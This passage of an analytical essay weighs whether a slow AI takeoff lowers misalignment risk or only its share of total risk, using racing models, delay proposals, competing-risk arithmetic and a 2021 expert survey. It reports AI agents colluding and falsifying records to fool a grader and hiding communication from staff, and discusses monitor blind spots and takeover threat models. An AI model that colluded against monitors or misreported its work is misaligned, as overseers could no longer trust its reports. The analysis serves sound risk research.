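If AI is hard to improve, it may also be hard to make safe. Suppose that, in the simplified example, whatever doubles takeoff from 24 to 48 months also halves the rate at which researchers learn about safety. By the end of takeoff they know only as much as they would have after the 24-month takeoff, but they have been exposed to the systems for twice as long. The risk rises from 43% to 52%. If only capability research is harder and safety research continues at its old pace, the risk falls from 43% to 33%.

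Gan's model doesn't settle which is more likely. In the version where takeoff at full speed naturally lasts 36 months, Gan adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75%. The model does suggest one modest benefit of a naturally longer takeoff. If the advantage of arriving first stays the same, companies race less hard because a month of delay adds more safety. The risk from racing is 66% in the 36-month version and 77% in a nine-month version.

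When people slow AI down deliberately, the technology is the same as it would have been in a fast takeoff, so there is less reason to expect safety research to be harder. People can also direct resources to that research. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. People can also move quickly while systems are weak and wait when a test reveals a problem.

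The most detailed plan for a deliberately slow takeoff is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes the steps. The two governments control the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches the most brilliant humans, and set these systems to work on alignment. The systems may not be trustworthy yet, so the plan relies mainly on confining them to secure data centres.

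Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan A's writers give something like it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. These are the chances that governments and companies follow each path, not the chances of a catastrophe if they do, which could be much higher or lower.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues for slowing down by choice because safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, prefers standards that apply at every stage, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough, over a single long pause that ends once someone declares the problem solved.

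Deliberate slowness binds only the people who keep to it, whereas technical difficulty slows everyone. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. Each company counts only a third of the danger it creates and gains customers by arriving first. As a result, a racing company will accept another month of delay only if that lowers H by at least 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. In the model, an agreement that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House accord, doesn't slow the race.

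Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about the incentives. Suppose a country thinks extinction is 50% likely if it rushes to superintelligence first, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. It has a strong reason to rush if it expects its rival to. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could then hold back without being forced to, provided each believes the other will. In contrast, each of Gan's companies would gain by speeding up even if the others kept to the common pace. The difference comes from how much of the danger each side expects to bear, and from whether it believes in the danger at all.

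How much time is available depends on which countries agree to slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so American regulation alone could add roughly a year. Gan's model gives 47% for that case. An international agreement might add years or even decades.

### How delay could cost safety

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most developed argument against long delays. He considers when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched. If success would extend their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once gives them a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the risk of everyone dying is below about 97%. When Bostrom includes the option of launching later, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon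 falls far enough, or very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk little.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's paper mostly doesn't dispute that delay makes misalignment less likely. In its main models, the danger from AI falls as people wait. The drawback of waiting is that people die of other causes in the meantime. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still agree that a slower takeoff lowers the level of misalignment risk. The forum version of the paper explains that Bostrom also leaves out the interests of future generations and sets aside for later work the question of what timing would minimise existential risk.

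Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for civilisation as a whole. He uses a risk of about 0.1% a year that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers misalignment risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose misalignment risk starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year. The first year of delay removes five percentage points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about 14 years. If the risk from other dangers were 1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile for only about six years. Carlsmith thinks a few years of delay would easily pass this test under ideal conditions, but he is much less sure about real ones.

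Real delays can also raise misalignment risk itself. One fear is that an agreement collapses after companies have accumulated chips and methods they weren't allowed to use, and AI then improves suddenly. Suppose a planned 60-month takeoff reaches its halfway point after 30 months, and the second half then takes only three months. In the simplified example, the risk is still 31%, the same as if the takeoff had gone as planned, because researchers have already learned enough to make the later steps fairly safe. But if rushed steps are ten times as dangerous as careful ones, the risk is 43%, no better than in a steady 24-month takeoff. If nothing learned from the weaker systems applies to the stronger ones, it is 56%, about the same as in a 6-month takeoff.

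Plan A has a safeguard against this. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this could involve remote kill switches, or building data centres in third countries where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The safeguard would leave less unused capacity for a sudden race, but each government would have to make its most valuable machines vulnerable to the other.

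A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that if people pause AI development and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when it would matter more. Work may also move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. The official takeoff then becomes slower while the most dangerous development continues elsewhere.

Secret projects limit how long any agreement can last. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a government using them in secret would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after about four years, 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them could do at the start. Plan A tries to avoid this by slowing research on better algorithms, which could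 make the estimate of more than a decade realistic. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that the plan still lets researchers publish their ideas, and that one of those ideas might be efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

Carlsmith shares part of this worry, since governments can count data centres much more easily than they can monitor ideas. He thinks an agreement among many nations could hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could hold for decades. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research. In Gan's model, the first 12 months of delay lower the risk by 28 percentage points, and the next 39 months lower it by another 41 points.

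## The argument that slow takeoff makes other risks larger

A longer takeoff gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also gives everyone else more time to misuse AI, fight over it or seize power with it. The share claim starts from this. Written out in full, the argument for it is:

1. In a slow takeoff, more people and states have dangerous AI, and they have it for longer.
2. This raises the risk of misuse, of war and of a few people seizing power.
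3. The risk of a misalignment catastrophe does not rise as much.
4. So misalignment makes up a smaller share of the total risk.

The conclusion follows if "as much" means "in the same proportion". For example, if the other risks triple and misalignment risk doubles, misalignment's share of the total still falls. People who make this argument usually don't state the premise about misalignment, and their evidence about terrorists and governments can't support it.

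### More groups with dangerous AI, for longer

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a slow takeoff puts powerful AI into wide use for years. The effect on risk could be large. Suppose each group with access to a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If five groups have access for six months, the total risk is about 0.25%. If 50 groups have access for five years, it is about 22%.

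In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak sorts bad AI outcomes into five families: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller troubles combine. Several of these risks grow as AI spreads. Barak expects that companies won't always be able to keep advice about biological weapons from people who want it, because open models keep improving. A government could use AI against its political opponents, and AIs working as officials wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign. Nuclear powers might fear that AI will soon give their rivals a good defence, which would give them a reason to strike first.

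In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) described having believed in fast takeoff but now being at least half-persuaded of a slow one. Addison became much more worried about races to the bottom, but thought alignment might be easier. One commenter suggested that races would get worse because more companies and states have a reason to join in if AI becomes useful earlier in its development.

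Small wars could also spread dangerous abilities. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, mention Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They judge that small wars are likely to raise the risk of both great-power war and catastrophic terrorism as AI advances. But they are confident only about the direction of these effects, not their size, and so far fighters have passed on human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

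Time can also help defenders. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Programmers would no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and even a small charity could afford an AI security staff that works around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons, but he would use any time gained by restricting models to improve virus detection, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. Since attackers may adopt new tools sooner, a fast takeoff could bring attacks when defenders are weakest, so a slow takeoff may well carry less risk from cyberattacks.

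The premise is also doubtful for seizures of power. Although a slow takeoff gives a would-be autocrat more time, it also gives other people more time to resist. Rivals can probably erode a company's six-month lead during a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the same lead could give the company the most capable AI in the world before its nearest rival has started. Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and a fast takeoff would leave them even further behind.

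### How races affect misalignment

The conditions that make other risks larger can also make misalignment more dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats an unsafe race between developers as a social condition that makes unrecognised misalignment more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this can happen when a rival announces a breakthrough and a company cuts short its planned safety tests to respond quickly. If every company does the same, all of them become less safe and none gains an advantage.

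Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalize this mechanism in a model described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which reflects its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

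Suppose every team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The runner-up will give up all its precautions for a chance to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The chance of disaster is one minus the leader's safety level, so it rises on average from 67% to 83%. Teams that would much rather lose than cause a disaster wouldn't cut their precautions this far.

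Gan gets a similar result from a different model. In it, two racing companies finish takeoff in about 28 months with a 53% risk of catastrophe, three finish in 18 months with a 75% risk, and four finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk. Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at any given pace, so all of the increase comes from companies racing harder.

The shorter times also matter for the share claim. That claim depends on a slow takeoff with many competing developers, but competition tends to make takeoff faster. With many rivals, takeoff will probably last for years only if AI is hard to improve or an agreement slows developers down.

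Racing can also cancel part of the benefit of safety research. In Gan's model, if researchers learn about safety a quarter faster and companies keep their old pace, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But because each month is now less dangerous, the companies speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%.

However, wide access to AI doesn't have to intensify a race. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that companies would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Terrorists and hostile states could also read the findings, so misuse might grow while misalignment risk fell, as the share claim requires. But companies publish late and keep some research private, so part of the race remains.

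How much harm competition does depends on how much extra time, money and computing power it takes to make an AI system safe, which Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to Addison, calls the "alignment tax." Byrnes thought every company might accept a 1% tax, because companies want to control their own products and avoid lawsuits. He thought they were much less likely to accept a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of testing. Addison doubted that the head of a trillion-dollar company would give up even 10% of its budget without a lot of public pressure. Another commenter thought that small and medium-sized accidents during a slow takeoff could produce that pressure.

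Developers may also restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause, race or choose a speed in between. When neither firm is ahead, both pause as long as their AI isn't too far above what is safe, because ending the pause would start a race. Beyond that point, both race. Gan notes that such restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their AI can do. It is probably also harder with dozens of developers than with two.

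### More developers, more dependence and more wars

Every additional developer is another chance for a fatal mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. When several powers do this, it amounts to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each take a 10% risk, the total risk is about 27% if the risks are independent, but only 10% if their systems are so similar that all three would fail together or not at all.

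A slow takeoff also gives people time to become dependent on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process in which AI starts with emails and office tasks, then speeds up business so much that people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, essential infrastructure can't run without AI, and turning it off would deprive people of their livelihoods. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that companies and workers stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to replace those skills, so some may disappear before AI takes over the work.

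This makes misalignment harder to correct. If a hospital discovers a serious fault in its AI two years into takeoff, its staff can go back to the old procedures while engineers work on a fix. Ten years in, the staff may no longer remember those procedures, which gives the hospital a strong reason to keep using a system it distrusts. In a fast takeoff, the experienced staff would still be there, though they might not have enough time to act.

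War could increase the danger in other ways. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies short of time and money may deploy poorly aligned AI, and that a state whose institutions have broken down may replace officials with AI. This would give a misaligned system information and authority it could use for its own goals. The confusion of war could also make faults harder to find and stop. Kempkey and colleagues regard this as the most speculative part of their work. But armies want reliable weapons, and AI that helps officials without replacing them could improve oversight.

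*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that progress on alignment may make misuse easier, because an aligned system does what its user wants, even if the user is a terrorist. A slow takeoff that gave developers time to solve alignment could then lower both the level of misalignment risk and its share of total risk. But the paper also argues that many social measures, including mandatory outside risk assessments before deployment, probably reduce both misalignment and misuse risk. If a slow takeoff intensifies competition and governments drop such measures to keep up, both risks will rise.

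The premise that slow takeoff raises misalignment risk less than other risks is more plausible for some of those risks than for others. A terrorist who designs a virus with an AI model's help doesn't make the model any more likely to pursue goals of its own. If slow takeoff mostly adds misuse of this kind, misalignment's share of the total risk should fall. Races and wars push people to deploy AI they haven't made safe, so if slow takeoff mostly adds races and wars, misalignment risk may rise just as fast. This second conclusion assumes that a takeover by a hastily deployed system counts as misalignment and not as a result of the race.

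### Whether AI systems can check one another

Having many AI systems may also make it easier to catch a misaligned one. Barak thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task. A model may cheat at the task, or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a model told to monitor another has no reason to collude with it, because they share no secret goal. Each extra monitor then raises the chance of catching a fault, and the monitors can be as capable as the systems they watch.

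The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for this. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on the problems they were given, which fits Barak's description, but they also worked together without being told to and falsified some records to fool a grader. Agents with the same task can therefore cooperate against a monitor, even if the monitor doesn't join them.

Monitors may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, two monitors together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all monitors share, no number of monitors can bring the miss rate below 5%.

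There is evidence that AI models do share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from higher accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

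Contradictions expose some shared errors, as when a model accepts both a statement and its opposite. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), contradictions in models' answers reveal between 30% and 78% of the cases in which models wrongly agree. In the rest, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers are consistent. Looking for contradictions in the models' internal activity revealed between 5% and 77%.

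If every developer's AI has the same faults, ten developers are no more likely than one to produce a fatal fault, but the other nine systems probably won't detect it. If the faults differ, a fatal one is more likely to occur, but more systems are able to detect it. Different systems are safer than similar ones only if the others can stop a rogue system before it does irreversible damage.

Rivalry could also make a misaligned system reveal itself early. If it waits for a better chance to rebel, a newer and stronger system with different goals may overtake it, so it might act while people can still stop it.

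### When one catastrophe prevents another

Other dangers can also make a misalignment catastrophe less likely by happening first. Epidemiologists study this kind of pre-emption under the name "competing risks". In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock give the example of a patient who dies of a heart attack and so can't have a stroke. If fatal heart attacks become more common, fewer people live long enough to have a stroke, even though nothing has protected them against strokes.

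The effect can be large. Sørensen and colleagues studied 156,245 Danish patients with a first blood clot in a vein and estimated what share would have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within ten years. Treating patients who died of other causes as having left the study gives an estimate of 30.7%. Accounting for the fact that these patients could no longer have any of those outcomes lowers it to 23.5%. The difference was smaller in a comparison group from the general population, 23.2% against 20.2%, because fewer people died of other causes.

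The same reasoning applies to AI. Let m be the yearly hazard of a misalignment catastrophe and o the yearly hazard of a catastrophe from any other AI source, both constant. The probability that nothing has happened by year t is e^(−(m+o)t). Misalignment can strike first at that moment only if nothing has happened yet, so it does so at a rate of m × e^(−(m+o)t). Adding this up over T years gives the probability that misalignment strikes first:

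m/(m+o) × (1 − e^(−(m+o)T))

The probability that an AI catastrophe happens within T years is 1 − e^(−(m+o)T), and misalignment's share of that probability is m/(m+o). The table shows the results over ten years for invented hazards.

| Misalignment hazard (m) | Other hazard (o) | Misalignment strikes first | Something else strikes first | No catastrophe | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
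| 2% | 1% | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 14.4% | 36.0% | 49.7% | 29% |
| 2.4% | 5% | 17.0% | 35.3% | 47.7% | 32% |
| 1.64% | 1% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 76.8% | 62% |

Raising the other hazard from 1% to 5% a year lowers the probability of a misalignment catastrophe from 17.3% to 14.4% and its share of the total risk from 67% to 29%. The misalignment hazard is still 2% a year, so no AI system has become safer. The chance of getting through the decade without any catastrophe drops from about three in four to one in two.

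Developers could also have lowered the probability to 14.4% by correcting faults until the misalignment hazard fell to 1.64%, which would have raised the chance of avoiding every catastrophe to 77%. Pre-emption can even lower the probability while the misalignment hazard grows. If that hazard rises by a fifth, to 2.4%, and the other hazard rises to 5%, a misalignment catastrophe is still slightly less likely to come first than it was at the start.

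So even if the level of misalignment risk is lower in a slow takeoff, trial and error may not be the reason. To find out whether trial and error works, researchers would have to compare the misalignment hazards in slow and fast takeoffs. Sørensen and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine. They recommend using the hazard for each separate cause to study what causes a disease, and overall probabilities to predict how many people will get it.

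Pre-emption also matters more over longer periods, so it is a bigger problem for comparisons involving slow takeoffs. With the annual misalignment hazard at 2%, raising the other annual hazard from 1% to 5% lowers the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by less than 0.05 percentage points over one year. Over 50 years, the same increase lowers that probability from 52% to 28%.

This calculation assumes that any catastrophe ends the danger from misaligned AI, which may not be true. An AI takeover would probably rule out a later war between human governments, but a war that killed a tenth of humanity might leave several AI laboratories running. Epidemiologists call these semi-competing risks, because one event rules out the other but not the reverse. If other catastrophes had no effect on the misalignment hazard, the ten-year probability of a misalignment catastrophe would be 18.1%, however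 common the others were. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories might lower that probability. But if another catastrophe led survivors to rush untested AI into use, doubling the misalignment hazard to 4% a year, the probability would be 21.4%, given a 5% annual hazard of other catastrophes.

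## Where published arguments slide from one claim to the other

When another catastrophe becomes more likely to happen first, a misalignment catastrophe becomes less likely, even though no AI system is safer. A 2021 survey of researchers may contain an example of this, but readers can easily draw conclusions from it that its questions can't support.

### What the 2021 survey measured

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They then said how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was to blame. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the scenarios in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*:

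- "Superintelligence", in which AI goes very quickly from human level to far beyond it and acts on untested goals;
- influence-seeking, in which many AI systems behave well to gain power and then turn on people when something disrupts human control;
- optimising the wrong thing, in which AI improves what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, at the expense of what they want;
- a war between countries that AI somehow brings about;
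- deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists or dictators.

The first three of the five scenarios are forms of misalignment. Respondents were asked to assume a catastrophe, so their answers are shares and don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. This sum is too low because many respondents strongly favoured one scenario. Someone who gives influence-seeking 45% and the other two misalignment scenarios 3% each pulls two of the three medians down, but still attributes about half of the risk to misalignment. In the survey, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

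The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. Counting catastrophes caused by too little AI makes the total larger and so makes misalignment's share smaller.

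In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The survey's designers noted that respondents might have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, without finding fast takeoff or the scenario's other premises any less plausible. The 69% figure is the result most easily misread as showing that experts had become less afraid of misaligned AI.

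Third, respondents may have moved probability from "Superintelligence" to the slower misalignment scenarios. In the table, three invented researchers start with the same beliefs, and all halve "Superintelligence"'s share of the total.

| Researcher | "Superintelligence" | Other misalignment | Other AI sources | Total | Share of "Superintelligence" | All misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
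| First year in the field | 6% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 50% | 8% |
| Now finds the scenario less plausible | 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 4% |
| Now expects misalignment to act more slowly | 3% | 5% | 4% | 12% | 25% | 8% |
| Now expects far more war and misuse | 6% | 2% | 16% | 24% | 25% | 8% |

Only the researcher who finds the scenario less plausible than before has lowered their estimate of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. To tell the three apart, a survey would have to ask for the probability of each scenario without assuming a catastrophe, both now and in the respondent's first year.

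### How a total became a misalignment risk

The same survey also asked about the total risk from AI, and the median respondent put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10%, or 5% within 50 years. Near the start of his post, Alexander accurately reports this as about a 10% chance of an "AI-related catastrophe". In his closing takeaways, however, he writes that people who work on aligning AI see a 10% probability that *unaligned* AI will cause human extinction.

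That sentence changes three things. It attributes the whole risk to misalignment, although Alexander has just described war and misuse as separate scenarios with similar shares. It replaces existential catastrophe with extinction, though a permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. And it attributes the estimate to alignment researchers, when the respondents also included people who work on government and policy, who Alexander notes were somewhat more worried about war and misuse.

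A respondent who gave both medians, 10% for the total and 50% for misalignment's share, would put misalignment risk at 5%, half of Alexander's figure. But we can't assume that 5% is typical of the group, because respondents with high totals may also have attributed more of the risk to misalignment. The mean total was 23%, more than twice the median, so some respondents were very pessimistic. If they mostly feared misaligned AI, the mean misalignment risk would be well over half of 23%. The right method is to multiply each respondent's total by that respondent's share, then take the median of the results.

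Another survey from about the same time shows how uncertain the 10% was. Its designer, who worked at MIRI, asked directly about the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, three times the other survey's median for all AI catastrophes, even though this risk is only part of that total. Different people answered the two surveys, and MIRI staff, who are unusually pessimistic, made up a larger share of this survey's 44 respondents than of the other's. But the median was still 26% after excluding them and the people who gave no affiliation. The format may also have mattered, because the survey with the lower figure offered a list of answers with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

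Elsewhere in the post, Alexander carefully distinguishes the two claims. He had expected war and misuse to get higher shares than "Superintelligence" because people might use AI to destroy the world before superintelligence arrives, even if the fears about superintelligence are entirely correct. This argument from pre-emption doesn't require misaligned AI to be any less dangerous.

All these answers predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how people reasoned about AI risk than of what researchers think now.

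### What "more concerned" means

In informal discussions, a comparison can easily turn into a claim about the level of risk. In one discussion, about a reply to researcher Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case for existential risk from AI, a commenter and one of the reply's writers were both discussing the level claim. The commenter thought Grace's post gave good reasons to believe that things would go well if takeoff was slow, and that the reply hadn't done enough to refute them. The writer answered that the main question was how much slow takeoff helps, because most of the reasons to expect trial and error to fail, such as deception, would still apply.

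The commenter had also said they were "more concerned" that AI would have too few examples to learn human preferences from than about certain other technical failures. Someone else objected that deceptive AI was the default, so ruling out a sudden takeoff "doesn't change much regarding risk in total". The commenter explained that being more concerned about one problem didn't mean being unconcerned about the others. They added, "I make this mistake all the time", and said it happened when people called themselves more concerned about present-day issues than about existential risk. The mistake is to hear that someone is less concerned about one danger than another and conclude that they consider it minor, when they may still consider it serious.

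The objection about deceptive AI has a smaller problem, which would be fixed by replacing "risk in total" with "misalignment risk". If deception is the default at any speed, that is a reason to think slow takeoff doesn't much change misalignment risk. Total risk could still rise a great deal if slow takeoff leads to more wars and terrorism, or fall if it gives governments time to prevent them.

Another discussion concerned a proposal to train language models to be truthful. Its writer thought this work would be especially useful if takeoff was slow and if "our current picture of the risks" was incomplete. When a reader asked what the second condition meant, the writer rephrased it as a claim about shares, saying that a significant portion of the total risk comes from sources other than power-seeking misalignment. The writer gave a separate reason for the first condition, that trying to catch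 misalignment early is less valuable if AI is going to improve in a sudden jump. So the writer didn't infer either claim from the other.

The reader still couldn't tell whether to agree. They thought misalignment would probably cause an existential catastrophe. But they also saw a more than 20% chance that AI persuasion tools would first ruin people's ability to solve misalignment, and a more than 20% chance that other social and philosophical problems would be fatal even if people solved it.

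An example with assumed numbers shows why this was a hard question. Suppose misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability 60%, and other problems cause one in a fifth of the remaining cases, which adds 8 percentage points. The total risk is then 68%, of which misalignment makes up 88% and other sources 12%. Suppose also that people would have prevented 20 of the 60 points if persuasion tools hadn't ruined their judgment. If those 20 points are attributed to the tools, other sources make up 41% of the same total.

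The writer replied that there was no particular cutoff for a "significant portion". The larger the other risks, the stronger the case for work on truthfulness compared with other research. This version of the condition is better because it depends on the size of the other risks, which a person can estimate without first deciding misalignment's share of the total.

### One risk down and another up

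A writer can make both claims without inferring either from the other by giving evidence for each. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that current AI's unreliability makes a sudden takeover unlikely and a slower kind of harm more likely.

The evidence about takeover comes from the difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time. A model that completes a task on 80% of attempts will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time, but all four times only 41% of the time. In a test on real tax work, the best models were correct on 78% of single attempts, but got five in a row right only 29% of the time. Companies seem to have noticed this, since in a study of AI agents in actual use, 68% of those the researchers could measure took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Skorburg argues that every route to a takeover would require far more reliability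 than this. For example, an AI system might have to run a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught.

This is evidence about the level of one risk, but its strength depends on what happens after a failure. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step plan, it completes the whole plan about 11% of the time. If a hundred agents try independently and nobody reacts to the failures, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If people shut down every agent after the first failure, the chance that any agent succeeds is close to 11% again. OpenAI's agents kept finding ways to communicate for about eight weeks after staff first saw them do so, which suggests that people won't always react in time.

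Skorburg says only that unreliability protects people "for now", and expects the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it to close. The argument therefore supports a lower takeover risk over the next few years, but not necessarily over a whole slow takeoff, which would include the years after the gap closes. Skorburg should specify the period the argument covers.

The evidence for the rising risk is different. Skorburg expects organisations to make AI reliable by rebuilding human work around it, as Waymo did when it first ran its driverless cars in carefully chosen suburbs. The fear is that people will hand over so much to AI that they can't easily take it back. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative", because many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, and contrasts it with a "decisive" risk such as a takeover.

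But an accumulative catastrophe can also be a misalignment catastrophe, as when AI systems with unintended goals slowly acquire the power that people hand over. So the risk of sudden takeover could fall while misalignment risk stays the same or rises. To support either the level claim or the share claim, the argument would need an estimate of how many slow handovers would end with misaligned systems in control.

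### Gradual change and each separate risk

The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They also discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but deliberately give no probabilities for them, so the essay can't be cited for either the level of misalignment risk or its share of the total.

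Narayanan and Kapoor give largely separate arguments for expecting AI to spread slowly and for thinking it fairly safe, though readers could easily suppose that the second conclusion depends on the first. Their economic forecast depends on obstacles to adoption, such as regulation and the need to reorganise companies. Their view of safety depends mainly on the belief that people can keep even unaligned AI under control without a scientific breakthrough. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that the two sets of arguments "don't overlap much", so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

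The writer Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but feared that it would quickly create dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a response published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, disagrees with him about what governments should do but accepts that slow adoption doesn't prevent misuse. A hospital may need years to change its procedures before it can use a new AI system, while a criminal can start using the same system the day it comes out. The response argues that the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

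This also affects the share claim. If attackers can use new AI immediately, misuse could grow quickly even while the economy changes slowly. But the same would be true in a fast takeoff, so slow adoption alone doesn't show that a slow takeoff has more misuse. Slow adoption does affect how long attackers have dangerous tools before hospitals and power companies improve their defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes link safety to gradual change. In their newsletter's summary of the thesis, both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there is less need to worry about how fast its capabilities improve. This works well for job losses, since a model that nobody uses can't replace anyone, but less well for misalignment. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did its damage during testing, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Harm during testing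 doesn't depend on how quickly customers adopt AI, so the argument would also need the premise that developers can contain the AI they are still testing.

By September 2026, incidents like this had led to a much longer discussion of safety. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called alignment only one part of a broad set of defences and described society's resilience to AI harms as the most neglected part. This claim is about which defences need more attention, and a person could agree with it regardless of how high misalignment risk is or what share of the total risk it makes up.

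The original essay calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. "Speculative" means that there is little evidence for estimating a risk, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the risk is small. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating "speculative risk" as a separate category and then giving it lower priority. The objection is fair with respect to probability, since not knowing whether a danger is 1% or 30% likely is no reason to treat it as 1%.

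*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes a different step. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore "normal". This is a good criticism of anyone who reasons that way about safety, but it is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue separately that people can control AI. If that separate argument fails, gradual adoption gives little support to their conclusion about misalignment.

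### How often the argument appears

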